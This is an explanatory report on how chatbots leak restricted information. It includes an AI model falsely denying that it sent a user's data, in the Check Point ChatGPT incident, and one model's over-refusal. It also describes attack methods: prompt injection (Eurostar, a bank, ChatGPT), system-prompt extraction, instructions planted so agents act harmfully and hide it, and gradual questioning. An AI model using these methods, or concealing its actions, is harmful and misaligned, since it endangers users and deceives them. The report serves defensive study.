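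### Deciding without consulting the secret

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim published the remedy, called simulatable auditing, in 2005. The software must decide whether to refuse using only the user's earlier questions, the answers she received and her new question. She already has all this information and could predict the decision herself, so she learns nothing new from a refusal.

After giving the sum as 15, such software must always refuse to give the largest number, because if the numbers were 5, 5 and 5, the answer would reveal all three. It refuses even if the real numbers are 3, 4 and 8 and the answer would be harmless. Deng (2010), in *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases*, extends the method to releasing whole tables of records and tries to reduce needless refusals.

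The travel company could in principle do something similar. For each question, its software could run the model 64 times, once with each possible week in the memo, and compare the replies. It would send one of them if they all gave the same information, and refuse otherwise. The decision would be the same whichever week was the real one, so a refusal would reveal nothing about the date.

Of the six questions, the assistant would answer only the ones about today's fare and past rises. It would have to refuse to say how long a quote lasts even if the rise were a year away, because the answer would be different in two of the 64 versions. The company would also have to pay for 64 replies to every question and need a reliable way to tell whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. The method would not protect the date if another document, such as a staffing note, contained the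 real week and stayed the same in all 64 versions.

A simpler approach is to use a separate filter, without access to the memo, to recognise questions about future prices. Its refusals could not depend on the date either. But the filter would have no basis for blocking the job applicant's question about extra staff, because only someone who knew the secret could see how the question relates to it. A filter with the memo could make that connection, but its refusals might then reveal the date.

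### Neither confirm nor deny

Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask whether a public authority holds certain information, and the authority must usually say whether it does, even if it may withhold the contents. When a refusal would itself be revealing, the standard reply is to neither confirm nor deny holding the information. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither confirm nor deny* (2017), guidance on similar rules there, gives the example of someone asking about covert surveillance cameras on a street called Broadway. If the authority withheld the details under an ordinary exemption, it would be admitting that the cameras exist, so it should give the standard reply instead.

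Refusing to confirm or deny works only if authorities also do it when they have nothing to hide. If they said "no" about every street without cameras, people could infer that there was a camera on the one street where they declined to answer. The ICO's guidance therefore lets authorities give this reply when they hold nothing, and asks them to use it consistently for the same kind of request. People can also uncover a secret by comparing answers from different organisations. The ICO's *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny* describes a case in which West Yorkshire Police refused to say whether they had a contract for software to monitor social media. The Commissioner agreed with the refusal, partly because people could compare the answers of different police forces. A travel company has the same problem if its telephone staff say "no" where its chatbot declines to answer.

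In a recent case, Edward Williams asked the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, for three taxi invoices for journeys taking asylum seekers to and from a named hotel. The ministry would not say whether it had any, because confirmation might attract attacks on people staying there. The Information Commissioner ruled in its favour without finding out whether the invoices existed, so his decision could not reveal the answer. Williams appealed, arguing that the press had already reported the hotel's use and that officials had openly confirmed other sites. The First-tier Tribunal unanimously dismissed his appeal in *Edward Williams v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026).

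Withholding confirmation harms people with good reasons to ask. The Commissioner accepted that confirmation would have made the treatment of asylum seekers more transparent. Privacy International's *A Freedom of Information Case Study* (2018) recounts the campaign group's long effort to learn whether police forces had bought IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast to identify nearby phones. The public can hardly debate how the police should use such a device without being able to find out whether they have one.

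The law therefore limits when an authority can refuse to say whether it holds information. For many exemptions, the authority must show that the public interest favours silence. In the ICO's *Royal Holloway University of London* (2020), the Commissioner rejected the university's claim that commercial interests justified neither confirming nor denying that it held information about planning for a no-deal Brexit. Information Rights and Wrongs' *NCND for personal data*, a specialist blog post, praises a tribunal for rejecting the same kind of reply about reviews of an NHS trust's management, one of which a trade journal had already reported on. The ICO also warns that the reply makes less sense when a request is very broad. A regulator can safely confirm that it holds complaints about banks in general, but confirming a complaint about one branch last month might do harm.

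For the booking assistant, the equivalent is to always reply, in the same words, that the company doesn't comment on future prices, whether or not it plans to change them. If a customer asked in each of the 64 weeks whether prices would rise that week, the assistant would withhold a reassuring "no" 63 times to avoid revealing a single "yes". The system prompt would also need a permanent instruction about all future prices, because its present wording reveals that a rise is coming.

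### Secrets with sharp boundaries

Many secrets are easier to protect than the date. A password is an exact string, and a booking record belongs to a known passenger, so the company can protect both without relying on the model's judgement.

Access controls can handle even some of the cases that seem delicate under contextual integrity. *Privacy Conductor* compares role-based controls, which can't express the conditions for sharing information, with attribute-based controls, which can. The travel company could add a field to each booking that lists the people the passenger is happy to inform. If the brother logged in and his name was on the list, the software would release the arrival time without the model having to judge anything.

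Even then, the company has to be careful about how the assistant refuses. The ICO's guidance describes a request to the Department for Education about complaints against Dominic Cummings, a former government adviser. Either confirming or denying that it held any would have revealed whether people had complained about him. For the same reason, the assistant should give strangers the same reply whether or not the passenger they ask about has a booking.

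Better instructions would also remove much of the ambiguity about fares. The company could tell the assistant to quote today's prices, state how long quotes last and treat past rises as public. It could reserve the fixed sentence for questions about future prices. It could also have the assistant give booking advice from general knowledge, and leave the memo out of the text so that it can't influence that advice. If the company also honoured its quotes, the model would have little left to judge in the six questions.

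The answer about past price rises would still narrow the date to eight possible weeks. No wording of the system prompt can change that, because the history is already public. To make the date harder to guess, the company would have to raise its prices at a less predictable time of year.

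## How often do ordinary-looking questions bring out restricted content?

A customer who asks a travel company's chatbot ordinary questions about fares can learn which week prices will rise. The company would want to know how often this happens before deciding how much to spend on preventing it. Published rates range from below 1% to 100%, largely because the studies count different things.

### Three rates

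Suppose the assistant gives away the date in 1% of its replies to questions about future fares. This is a rate per question.

An analyst who wants the date will ask more than once. If each question has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, she has about a 33% chance of getting it within 40 questions. That 33% is a success rate per determined attempt, and such a rate means little unless the study also states how many questions the attacker could ask.

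Most customers never ask about future fares. If one conversation in 50 includes a single such question, the assistant reveals the date in one in 5,000 ordinary conversations. A company with 100,000 conversations a month would still have about 20 disclosures, mostly to people who weren't looking for a secret.

So 1%, 33% and 0.02% can all be accurate figures for the same assistant. Someone selling filters would probably quote 33%, while the company's press office would probably quote 0.02%.

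Converting one rate into another is risky because replies to the same person are rarely independent. The same question can also get different replies, since most chatbots choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines both problems for forbidden content by varying the number of attempts allowed to two jailbreak methods and by having models answer unchanged requests several times.

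Cisco's single-prompt tests gave rates per question, but the questions asked for forbidden content. The audit by Das and colleagues gave rates per determined attempt, in which a questioner had up to 100 turns to get one private fact.

### Ordinary questions to a document store

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) provide detailed figures per question in *Silent Leaks*. They built RAG assistants on five collections of documents and sent each assistant 256 questions, one at a time. The questioner usually knew only the collection's general subject. It asked ordinary questions about that subject, such as how a type of illness shows itself and how doctors treat it, and used the replies to move on to subjects it hadn't covered.

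For comparison, the researchers tried three overt methods that use prompt injection or jailbreaks to make an assistant reveal its documents. They tested every method without defences and then with input checks, namely a test for malicious intent, a keyword filter and a defensive instruction to the model. The table shows the share of questions each assistant answered when it ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

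| Document store | Ordinary questions, no defences | Ordinary questions, input checks | Overt methods, no defences | Overt methods, input checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues | 92% | 92% | 48–99% | 0% |
| Harry Potter | 78% | 77% | 33–100% | 0% |
| Pokémon | 69% | 59% | 29–98% | 0% |
| General knowledge | 89% | 86% | 35–96% | 0% |
| Legal contracts | 94% | 93% | 23–98% | 0% |

The input checks stopped every overt request but made little difference to the ordinary questions, except on Pokémon. This agrees with the filter results of Glukhov and colleagues.

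Wording alone made a large difference in another test, which used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Wang and colleagues compared natural questions built around a keyword with blunt requests for all the information about it. For medicine, the assistant answered 99% of the natural questions and 53% of the blunt requests. The figures were 94% and 16% for Harry Potter, and 83% and 20% for Pokémon.

#### What counts as success

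The paper calls these percentages attack success rates. An attempt succeeds if the assistant gives an answer and no filter blocks it, whether or not the answer contains anything restricted. For example, a customer's question about today's price for a flight to Lisbon counts as a successful attack if the assistant gives the price. Refusals and "I don't know" replies count as failures, so the lower figures for Pokémon may partly reflect gaps in the store.

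The percentage of questions answered depends little on the attack, because a medical assistant's job is to answer medical questions. The researchers also had a language model make up medical questions, with no method for choosing subjects. The assistant answered 97% of these, compared with 92% for the full method.

The method helped the questioner cover more of the store. Wang and colleagues measure this with extraction efficiency, the number of different documents the software fetched for answered questions divided by the most it could have fetched. The made-up medical questions scored 0.45 and the full method scored 0.88 with the input checks on.

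These scores are a share of the most documents the questions could bring up, not of the whole collection. The claim in the paper's introduction that the method "extracts over 91% of text chunks" can therefore be misread as meaning nearly the whole store. The medical collection has 112,000 rows. If the software gives the model four documents per question, as it did in one of the paper's tests, 256 questions can bring up at most 1,024 documents. A score of 0.88 then means about 900 documents, or 0.8% of the collection. Even at sixteen documents per question, the maximum would be under 4%.

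The score also counts a document as extracted if the software fetches it for a question that gets answered, even if it uses none of the document in the reply, which is all the questioner sees.

#### What the replies contained

Wang and colleagues asked the model the same 256 questions without a document store to find out how much of its replies came from the documents. They scored each set of replies for similarity in meaning to the documents, with 1 as a perfect match. For medicine, the replies scored 0.71 with the store and 0.58 without it. Overlap in wording was 0.28 with the store and 0.11 without it. The store clearly contributed, but much of the resemblance came from the subject and what the model already knew.

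The best evidence that the ordinary questions extracted something useful comes from multiple-choice tests that DeepSeek-V3 took using the collected replies as reference material. On Pokémon, it got 92% right with the replies to ordinary questions and 17% with the results of two overt methods that the input checks had blocked. On medicine, it got 93% and 44%.

In a harder test, the researchers asked the Pokémon assistant 512 questions, built a substitute from its replies and tested the substitute on 1,000 entries. The result was weaker, with the substitute getting 43% of the multiple-choice questions right. That is still a useful start for someone who wants to avoid the cost of building a knowledge base. The paper cites an estimate of $10 million for YAGO, a large public one.

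These results are more about copying a knowledge base than revealing information marked as secret. The assistants were meant to answer from their documents, and the main tests did not designate any facts to withhold. The medical dialogues may well have contained private details, but the success rate doesn't measure how many were revealed. The summary of the paper's first version, from 2025, ended with a warning about privacy, but the final version's summary ends by mentioning copyright infringement, which fits the evidence better.

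A rival could therefore probably copy a useful part of the travel company's destination guides with a few hundred ordinary questions, and input filters would hardly slow it down. The results give almost no evidence about whether the rival's analyst would learn the week of the price rise, because testing that requires an assistant with specific facts to protect.

### Marked secrets and five ways of asking

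*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, May 2026) provides such a test. It covers 22 models and 7,852 artificial cases in ten fields, including travel, medicine and recruitment. In each case, an agent has a document, a task, and a policy on what it may share. Another model requests the information the task requires and also tries to get the protected details from the agent, usually about six items such as a patient's name, phone number and hospital number.

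The researchers report the share of protected details that the agent withheld. The table instead shows the share it disclosed, averaged over all 22 models.

| Way of asking | Protected details disclosed |
|---|---|
| One direct request for everything | 10.3% |
| Prompt injection | 12.7% |
| Claiming a trusted role, such as auditor | 17.1% |
| Progressive questions over three to six turns | 21.9% |
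| Yes/no or multiple-choice questions | 33.9% |

Progressive questions brought out about twice as much restricted content as direct requests, and yes/no questions brought out more than three times as much. Both also brought out more than prompt injection. A company that tested its chatbot only with direct requests and injections would therefore underestimate how much restricted content it reveals, at least if the chatbot used an average model from this group.

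The way of asking affected disclosure far more than the kind of rule did. Agents disclosed 17.4% of the protected details under rules that allowed sharing on certain conditions, and 21.3% under rules that allowed only a less precise version, such as a person's country but not the city. Rules allowing only a less precise version were the least effective of the five kinds tested. They are also the closest to what the travel company wants, an assistant that talks about fares but stays vague about future ones.

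#### Differences between models

Few models were close to the average. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, disclosed 0.14% of the protected details. Its rates for the five ways of asking were so similar that the highest can't have been much above 0.4%. GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B also stayed below 1% overall, and their rates varied little with the way of asking.

Three open models disclosed more than half of the protected details under both progressive and yes/no questioning. The last column in this table covers direct requests, role claims and injection, and is calculated from each model's overall average.

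| Model | Yes/no questions | Progressive questions | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70.3% | 53.6% | 29.1% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.7% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 66.8% | 58.2% | 44.5% |

For Ministral, the paper also reports 30.6% for direct requests, which implies that role claims and injections averaged about 51.5%, not far below progressive questions. The largest gap on this model is between direct requests and the other methods.

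Size doesn't explain the weak results, since the 70-billion-parameter Apertus disclosed 42.2% of the protected details over all five ways of asking, while the 8-billion-parameter version disclosed 34.3%. A low rate doesn't always mean good judgement either. GLM-4.7-Flash disclosed only 1.1%, but partly because it over-refused. It shared only 61% of the information the task required, compared with 90% for GLM-5.1.

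One table gives a much worse result for Qwen3 32B than the others do, with 53.4% of details withheld instead of 77.3%. The averages across all models are correct only if the higher figure is used, so the lower one is probably an error.

#### Leaks that the score misses

POLAR-Bench comes close to measuring how often a determined attempt succeeds, but its attempts are short, and it reports the share of protected details leaked rather than the share of conversations with a leak. GPT-5.4 leaked 0.14% of the details. Since each case has six, it could have leaked something in as few as 0.14% of conversations, if it gave away all six each time, or as many as 0.84%, if it gave away only one each time.

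The ways of asking are hard to compare cleanly because a direct request was a single message, while progressive questioning had up to six, so some of its advantage may come from extra tries. Only progressive questioning adapted its questions to the replies, yet the yes/no questions did better. This suggests that splitting a request into small, answerable questions matters more than a clever build-up. But many of the yes/no questions may have asked fairly openly about protected details, and the weaker models may have failed to apply their rules. In that case, steering would explain only part of the result.

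The scoring is a more serious limitation. Software decides what leaked by searching the conversation for the protected values. An answer of "yes" contains none of them, so the software could miss every step as the analyst works out the date through yes-or-no questions.

A conversation published with the paper shows how much the privacy score can miss. The agent properly refused to give a customer's name, phone number and home address, but it mentioned that the customer was in Switzerland, had paid with an Amex card and had contacted support several times that month. It still received a perfect privacy score. None of those facts alone identifies anyone, but a questioner with a list of customers could use them to narrow it considerably.

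The scores above 99% are therefore good evidence that the leading models rarely state a protected detail outright in a short conversation. They are much weaker evidence about implicit leakage, which a series of yes/no questions is most likely to produce.

Counting refusals doesn't work either, because a reply can refuse a request and still disclose the information. In another published conversation, this one with prompt injection, the agent politely refused to give a patient's contact details, then listed his email address and phone number among the ways to reach him. By the end of the conversation, it had disclosed all six protected details. The opposite could happen in *Silent Leaks*, where a reply could answer a question without disclosing a secret.

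The choice of questioner may also make the best models look better than they are. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, asked all the questions in the main test. Zheng and colleagues tried two other questioners on two of the agents, and the weaker agent's privacy score changed by 3.9 percentage points. None of the questioners was among the strongest models of 2026. In the audit by Das and colleagues, a larger questioner got more information out of the same agent, so a stronger questioner might also do better against GPT-5.4.

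### Forty-one out of forty-one

The highest published rate is for system prompts. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026, revised June) reports that all 41 commercial models tested disclosed theirs. The attacking software had up to 20 attempts at each model, so this is the success rate of a persistent attack. Only eight of the models needed a longer conversation, and the other 33 disclosed their prompts in response to a single request.

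The result depends on how the researchers decided that a prompt was genuine. For most of the models, they had no true prompt to compare with, so they compared each model's answers with one another, both when they repeated an approach and when they switched to a different one. They counted the prompt as disclosed if the answers' average similarity in meaning was at least 0.7 out of 1.

But answers can agree and still be wrong. In the same study, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, however the researchers asked. A model can evidently repeat the same false account of itself and pass this kind of check.

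The models may also have had less to disclose than the headline suggests. The researchers accessed them through a service for programmers, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt. A model with no hidden prompt can still describe its usual behaviour consistently. The researchers graded about 28 of the 41 results as containing only a basic identity and generic principles, 12 as containing detailed rules, and one as reproducing actual wording.

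Some evidence supports the method. xAI has published the prompt for its chatbot Grok, and the extracted version scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the published one. Part of the extracted prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, scored 0.94 against a copy that others had recovered from the software. In tests with known prompts, agreement between answers also correlated closely with accuracy.

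*Just Ask* is good evidence that models readily talk about their instructions and that some reveal them in detail, but it is weak evidence that 41 confidential prompts were extracted. OWASP's advice not to treat the system prompt as a secret is sound whether or not they were.

### The missing rate from real traffic

All three studies used questions written by software, so none gives a rate per ordinary conversation. A search found no published rate from real customers' conversations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) goes outside the laboratory to study instructions that people have planted on public web pages, including how common they are and whether they work, but it does not cover what chatbots disclose to their users.

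The test results can't show how often ordinary questions bring out restricted content, because every questioner in POLAR-Bench is after the protected details, whereas most people who use a booking assistant want to book something. To estimate a rate per conversation, the travel company would need to know how often its customers' questions come close to the secret and what its assistant then tells them. It could learn this only from its logs, and a plain chat transcript leaves out many of the details it needs.

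| What to record | What it lets a reviewer decide |
|---|---|
| Every question and reply in full | Whether a reply stated the date |
| The passages and tool results the model received | Whether the assistant had the memo or was guessing |
| The version of the model, system prompt and filters | Which set-up the rate describes |
| The account, and what it was allowed to see | Whether this user was entitled to know |
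| A code that links one person's conversations | Whether separate replies add up |
| Refusals and blocked messages | How often the assistant turned away honest questions |

The company would also need a list of its protected facts, with the dates each became secret and stopped being secret. Without the dates, a reviewer might count a remark about the price rise as a leak even though the company had announced the rise that morning.

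#### Labelling the replies

Explicit leakage is fairly easy to label. For implicit leakage, a reviewer should note how many weeks remain possible after the conversation. The company could later decide how few remaining weeks count as a disclosure, and recalculate the rate if it changed that threshold.

Reviewers will disagree about how much a vague reply reveals, but reruns could help. The company could put a different week in the memo, resend the customer's messages, and see whether the replies change. If the assistant now advises booking by March instead of June, its advice depended on the secret. Replies also vary by chance, so the company would have to run the original version several times too.

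Reviewers don't need to guess why anyone asked, because the rate per ordinary conversation is about what came out.

#### How many conversations to read

Disclosures may be rare, so a small review can easily miss them. If the assistant gives away the date in one conversation in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no disclosures. A clean sample of that size shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 300 disclosures in a month with 100,000 conversations.

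Reviewers have much less to read if they use the record of retrieved passages. Suppose the software fetched the memo in 2,000 of those conversations. If reviewers read 600 of them at random and find no disclosure, the rate among the 2,000 is probably below 0.5%, or at most about ten disclosures a month. They would have to read 30,000 conversations to get the same assurance from a random sample of all conversations. They should still read some in which the software didn't fetch the memo, because another document, such as the note about call-centre shifts, might reveal the week.

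Wang and colleagues tested two software detectors meant to pick out suspicious conversations. The detectors caught nearly all the traffic from two overt attack methods, but much less of the traffic from ordinary-looking questions. When the researchers let them wrongly flag 10% of normal use, the first detector caught 24% of the ordinary-looking questions and the second caught 11%. With false alarms held to 1%, the first caught 3% and the second caught none.

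If 100 of the company's 100,000 monthly conversations involved deliberate steering, the better detector would flag 24 of them along with 9,990 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

#### Conversations that add up

A rate per conversation also misses people who spread their questions out. An analyst who asks every fortnight how long a quote is valid has a series of short, ordinary-looking conversations and learns something only from the last one. The company would have to count by person as well, using the code that links each customer's conversations. This count is unreliable for anonymous visitors, who can clear their browser data or use another phone, and it treats two colleagues who share notes as unrelated people.

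The log would itself contain restricted information. It would hold a copy of the memo for each time the software fetched it, along with everything customers had typed about their holidays, illnesses and relatives. The company would have to limit who could read the log, delete old entries, and keep the log out of the document store that the assistant searches.

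## What has happened with chatbots in public use?

A log would let the travel company calculate its own rate, but outsiders rarely see such logs. They rely on reports of incidents and flaws, and on contests to make chatbots break their rules. The incidents and flaws below, all reported in 2025 or 2026, involved plain questions or injected text, and none involved steering. This is only weak evidence that steering is rare, because a successful attempt leaves little to report.

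### A name and the word "address"

In December 2025, reporters at the news site Futurism tested xAI's chatbot, Grok, by entering the names of 33 private individuals in simple prompts, some as short as the name and the word "address" (Harrison Dupré, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*). Grok gave ten current home addresses, seven old ones and four current work addresses. In a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names, and it refused outright only once. (These counts add up to 34, so at least one is approximate or overlaps with another.) Grok often added unrequested phone numbers and relatives' addresses.

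Grok may not have broken any rule by giving out the addresses. xAI's terms forbid users from violating a person's privacy, but Grok's model card, which sets out how the model should behave, did not specifically list requests for personal information as harmful. The addresses also seem to have come from public websites. But those sites are cluttered and hard to search, and Grok matched their entries with social media and workplace pages, which would save a stalker most of the work. Officials face the same problem with unclassified facts, which can be more sensitive when someone compiles them.

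ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused similar requests, so a chatbot can search the web without disclosing everything it finds. xAI did not reply to Futurism. A month later, *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) urged chatbot companies to stop contributing to the exposure of people's addresses through data brokers, firms that trade in personal details.

In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak describes trying something similar on himself. ChatGPT gave him a former home address and an outdated phone number that he had used for many years. Both apparently came from a PDF of a freedom of information request he had made to a US regulator in 2016. Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused to give his number, and Grok still refused when he claimed that it was a matter of life and death. This is poor evidence that xAI had fixed the earlier problem, because Novak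 asked for a phone number, whereas Futurism had asked for addresses. Novak does not mention any fix by OpenAI.

Gemini also refused to give Novak's number. But when he entered a number he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini named him. A rule against giving out a person's number evidently did not stop the model from confirming one. The travel company's assistant could fail in the same way if it refused to say when prices will rise but answered when asked what is due to happen in the first week of May.

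Some people have learned that a chatbot was giving out their phone number only because strangers rang them. Novak summarises an article by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review* about people who received such calls, including a software developer in Israel whose number Gemini was giving to people who wanted customer service. Guo also covered continuing research into how chatbots help people find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

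In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that a Spanish engineer had received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months. Gemini and ChatGPT had given his private number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. The customers only wanted to contact those businesses, so a filter for suspicious questions would not have blocked their questions.

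### Confidential emails in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers employees' questions from their emails and files. A company can set a policy that stops Copilot from using anything with a confidential label. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot was using emails with that label anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the failure to a software error that affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

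Copilot summarised confidential emails in response to an ordinary work request, without any attack. But the word "expose" suggests more than Microsoft admits. Microsoft told Windows Report, for its article *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, that the user had written the emails and that nobody gained access to anything they weren't already authorised to see. If so, Copilot broke the employer's rule without telling anyone a secret. The rule was enforced by a software check, which failed. Security specialists recommend such checks over instructions to the model, but the checks can still have bugs.

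The writer at Office365ITPros tested the policy after the fix. He sent an email labeled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot to search for the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label. This reply is harmless when the person asking wrote the email. But it would confirm the project's existence to a colleague who had never heard of it, which is why public authorities sometimes neither confirm nor deny that they hold information.

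### Injected text

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners used prompt injection against the chatbot on Eurostar's website. With each new message, the customer's browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's software, which verified only that the latest message had passed the safety check. Donald could therefore edit an earlier message in his browser and finish with a harmless one, and the model would read both. He got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of its underlying model.

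Donald got no customer data. Eurostar told City AM (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the chatbot had never been connected to customer accounts. A critic writing on mldangelo.pages.dev accepts only one of the findings as a real bug and considers the leaked prompt unimportant because operators shouldn't treat prompts as secrets. OWASP gives the same advice. Still, a safety check that anyone can avoid by editing an old message is a serious weakness in a chatbot that might later handle bookings. Pen Test Partners said it published the flaws after Eurostar had fixed them, although Donald also wrote that he didn't know whether every fix was complete.

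The critic accepts that the website had a bug in how it displayed replies. It treated them as web code instead of plain text, so an injection could make the chatbot output code that the browser would run. Donald demonstrated this only in his own chat window. According to OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), Lenovo's customer-service chatbot had a similar combination of flaws that an attacker could have used to steal session cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in. Lenovo has since patched the flaws.

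A bank's chatbot had the same weakness, which was more dangerous there. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how an attacker could put code in the reference line of a bank transfer. When the recipient asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions, the code could run and give the attacker control of the recipient's banking session. The text reaches the chatbot as an indirect prompt injection would, but the harm comes from the browser running the code, so better model training might not have prevented it. The bank fixed the flaw quickly after the researchers reported it.

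The security company Check Point found a flaw in ChatGPT that attackers could exploit by having the user unknowingly deliver the injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* describes how someone might copy a prompt from a web page that promises better results and paste it into a conversation. Instructions in that prompt could make ChatGPT send the user's later messages and files to the attacker. ChatGPT runs code in an isolated environment that was supposed to be unable to send data out. But the environment could still look up website addresses, and those lookups can carry small pieces of data.

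Check Point demonstrated this with a PDF of laboratory results that included a patient's name. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data to anyone, it falsely answered no. OpenAI released a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published the flaw on 30 March. Nobody knows whether criminals had used it. Victims who asked ChatGPT would have got the same false answer, so few would have had anything to report.

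### Contests to make chatbots break their rules

Contests provide far more examples of attempts than incident reports do, and their organisers can count failures as well as successes. Players of Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023, wrote prompts to protect a secret and tried to defeat other players' prompts. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest at a machine-learning security conference that also allowed conversations of several turns.

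Teams first built defences around GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, each with a secret string in its system prompt, and then attacked other teams' defences. The organisers tested each defence on unrelated questions, since a chatbot that refused everything would be secure but useless, and accepted 44 of the 72 submitted. Attackers broke all 44 at least once.

Two much larger contests followed on a platform run by Gray Swan, the company that supplied the outside tests of Astra and Opus 5. The first, in March and April 2025, tested 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records. The second used 41 scenarios to test whether 13 models would follow instructions planted in emails, files and web pages.

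| Contest | Taking part | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt | Successes won by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | 163 registered teams | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4.0% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 people | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan, planted instructions | 464 people | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% | None, by design |

The three rates look similar but measure different things. In 2024, success meant submitting the correct secret. In 2025, it meant any of several violations, including forbidden purchases. In the third contest, success usually required the agent to carry out a harmful action and hide it from its user.

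The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per user session. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the report on the 2025 contest, uses sessions and gives an overall rate of 12.7%. For leaks of confidential information, attacks succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when contestants typed them into the chat and 29.8% when they planted them in other material, a method called indirect prompt injection.

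#### Longer conversations and harmless openings

The 2024 contest provides some evidence about gradual approaches. The published figures imply that attackers succeeded in about 3% of chats when they sent one message, 5% with two, 9% with three and 11% with four to seven. Beyond seven messages, the rate fell to about 5%.

However, contestants chose how long to continue, so they may have kept going when the model seemed close to revealing the secret, and stronger teams may have preferred longer chats. One winning team reported that starting with harmless questions, such as ones about geography, made the model more likely to comply later. This fits the idea that earlier turns can make a model less likely to refuse, but the team didn't run a controlled test. The harmless answers also revealed nothing about the secret, so this was not steering.

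The same team came closer to steering with requests that never mentioned the secret. It asked for help with code that needed a password, and the model sometimes filled in the real one. Debenedetti and colleagues don't report how many successes came from such requests.

The common strategies described in the report on the 2025 contest are all forms of injection. Contestants imitated the operator's instructions or the model's reasoning, or pretended that a new session had begun. Some probably used subtler methods too, since the contest allowed several turns, but the report has no separate count of them.

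#### An upper limit on what?

In the contest with planted instructions, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, because contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers usually lack these advantages.

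A team made up only of the contest's best entrants could well have done better, so "upper bound" is too strong. The contest was open to beginners, whose failed attempts lowered the average, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, also describes a three-week public challenge with large prizes, targeting agents as companies deploy them. Like Gray Swan's contest, it is about planted instructions, so it would add nothing to what is known about steering, no matter how many entries it receives.

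### Why steering is missing from the record

The contests were poorly suited to steering, so contestants had little reason to try it, even though it would work best on the travel company's booking assistant. In 2024 the secret was a random six-character string, which would not affect the answer to any honest question about billing or train times. The travel company's date, however, affects how long a quote lasts and whether a customer should book now.

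The prizes also encouraged speed. The 2024 contest ranked attackers by how many secrets they extracted with the fewest attempts, and the 2025 contest paid them based on how many successes they had and how quickly. Someone competing for that money will look for an attack that works on many models and is unlikely to ask one model 40 polite questions.

Contestants also knew that there was a secret to find, and the organisers told them when they had found it. A rival's analyst may not know that the travel company plans to raise its prices. Even if she works out a week for the increase, she can't ask anyone to confirm it. These two differences make the attacker's job easier in a contest than in real life, so success rates in contests could overstate some risks while missing steering almost entirely.

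Which flaws get reported depends on who looks for them. Security firms, whose business is finding such flaws, found the injections at Eurostar, the bank and OpenAI. Journalists tested whether chatbots would give out addresses because the test takes minutes and anyone can understand the result. To show that a chatbot had leaked a business secret through a dozen replies that each looked harmless, someone would have to know the secret, have the transcripts and think to compare them. Usually only the operator could do that, and it would have little reason to publish the result.

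Reports of chatbot flaws can get lost. Donald first wrote to Eurostar in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. After a colleague raised the matter on LinkedIn, Eurostar said it had no record of the report because it had since handed its reporting scheme to an outside company. At one point Eurostar suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost in the changeover.

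Differences in visibility can make the rarer of two risks look more common. Suppose that one in five successful injections becomes public, but only one in 1,000 successful cases of steering. If there were 50 injections and 1,000 cases of steering, the press would report about ten injections and one case of steering, although steering was 20 times as common. These numbers are invented, and steering could just as well be rare. The travel company might never find out how common steering was with its own assistant. If a rival launched a sale in the same week that the company's prices went up, its managers would probably suspect an employee before they thought to check the chatbot's answers about Lisbon.

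## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

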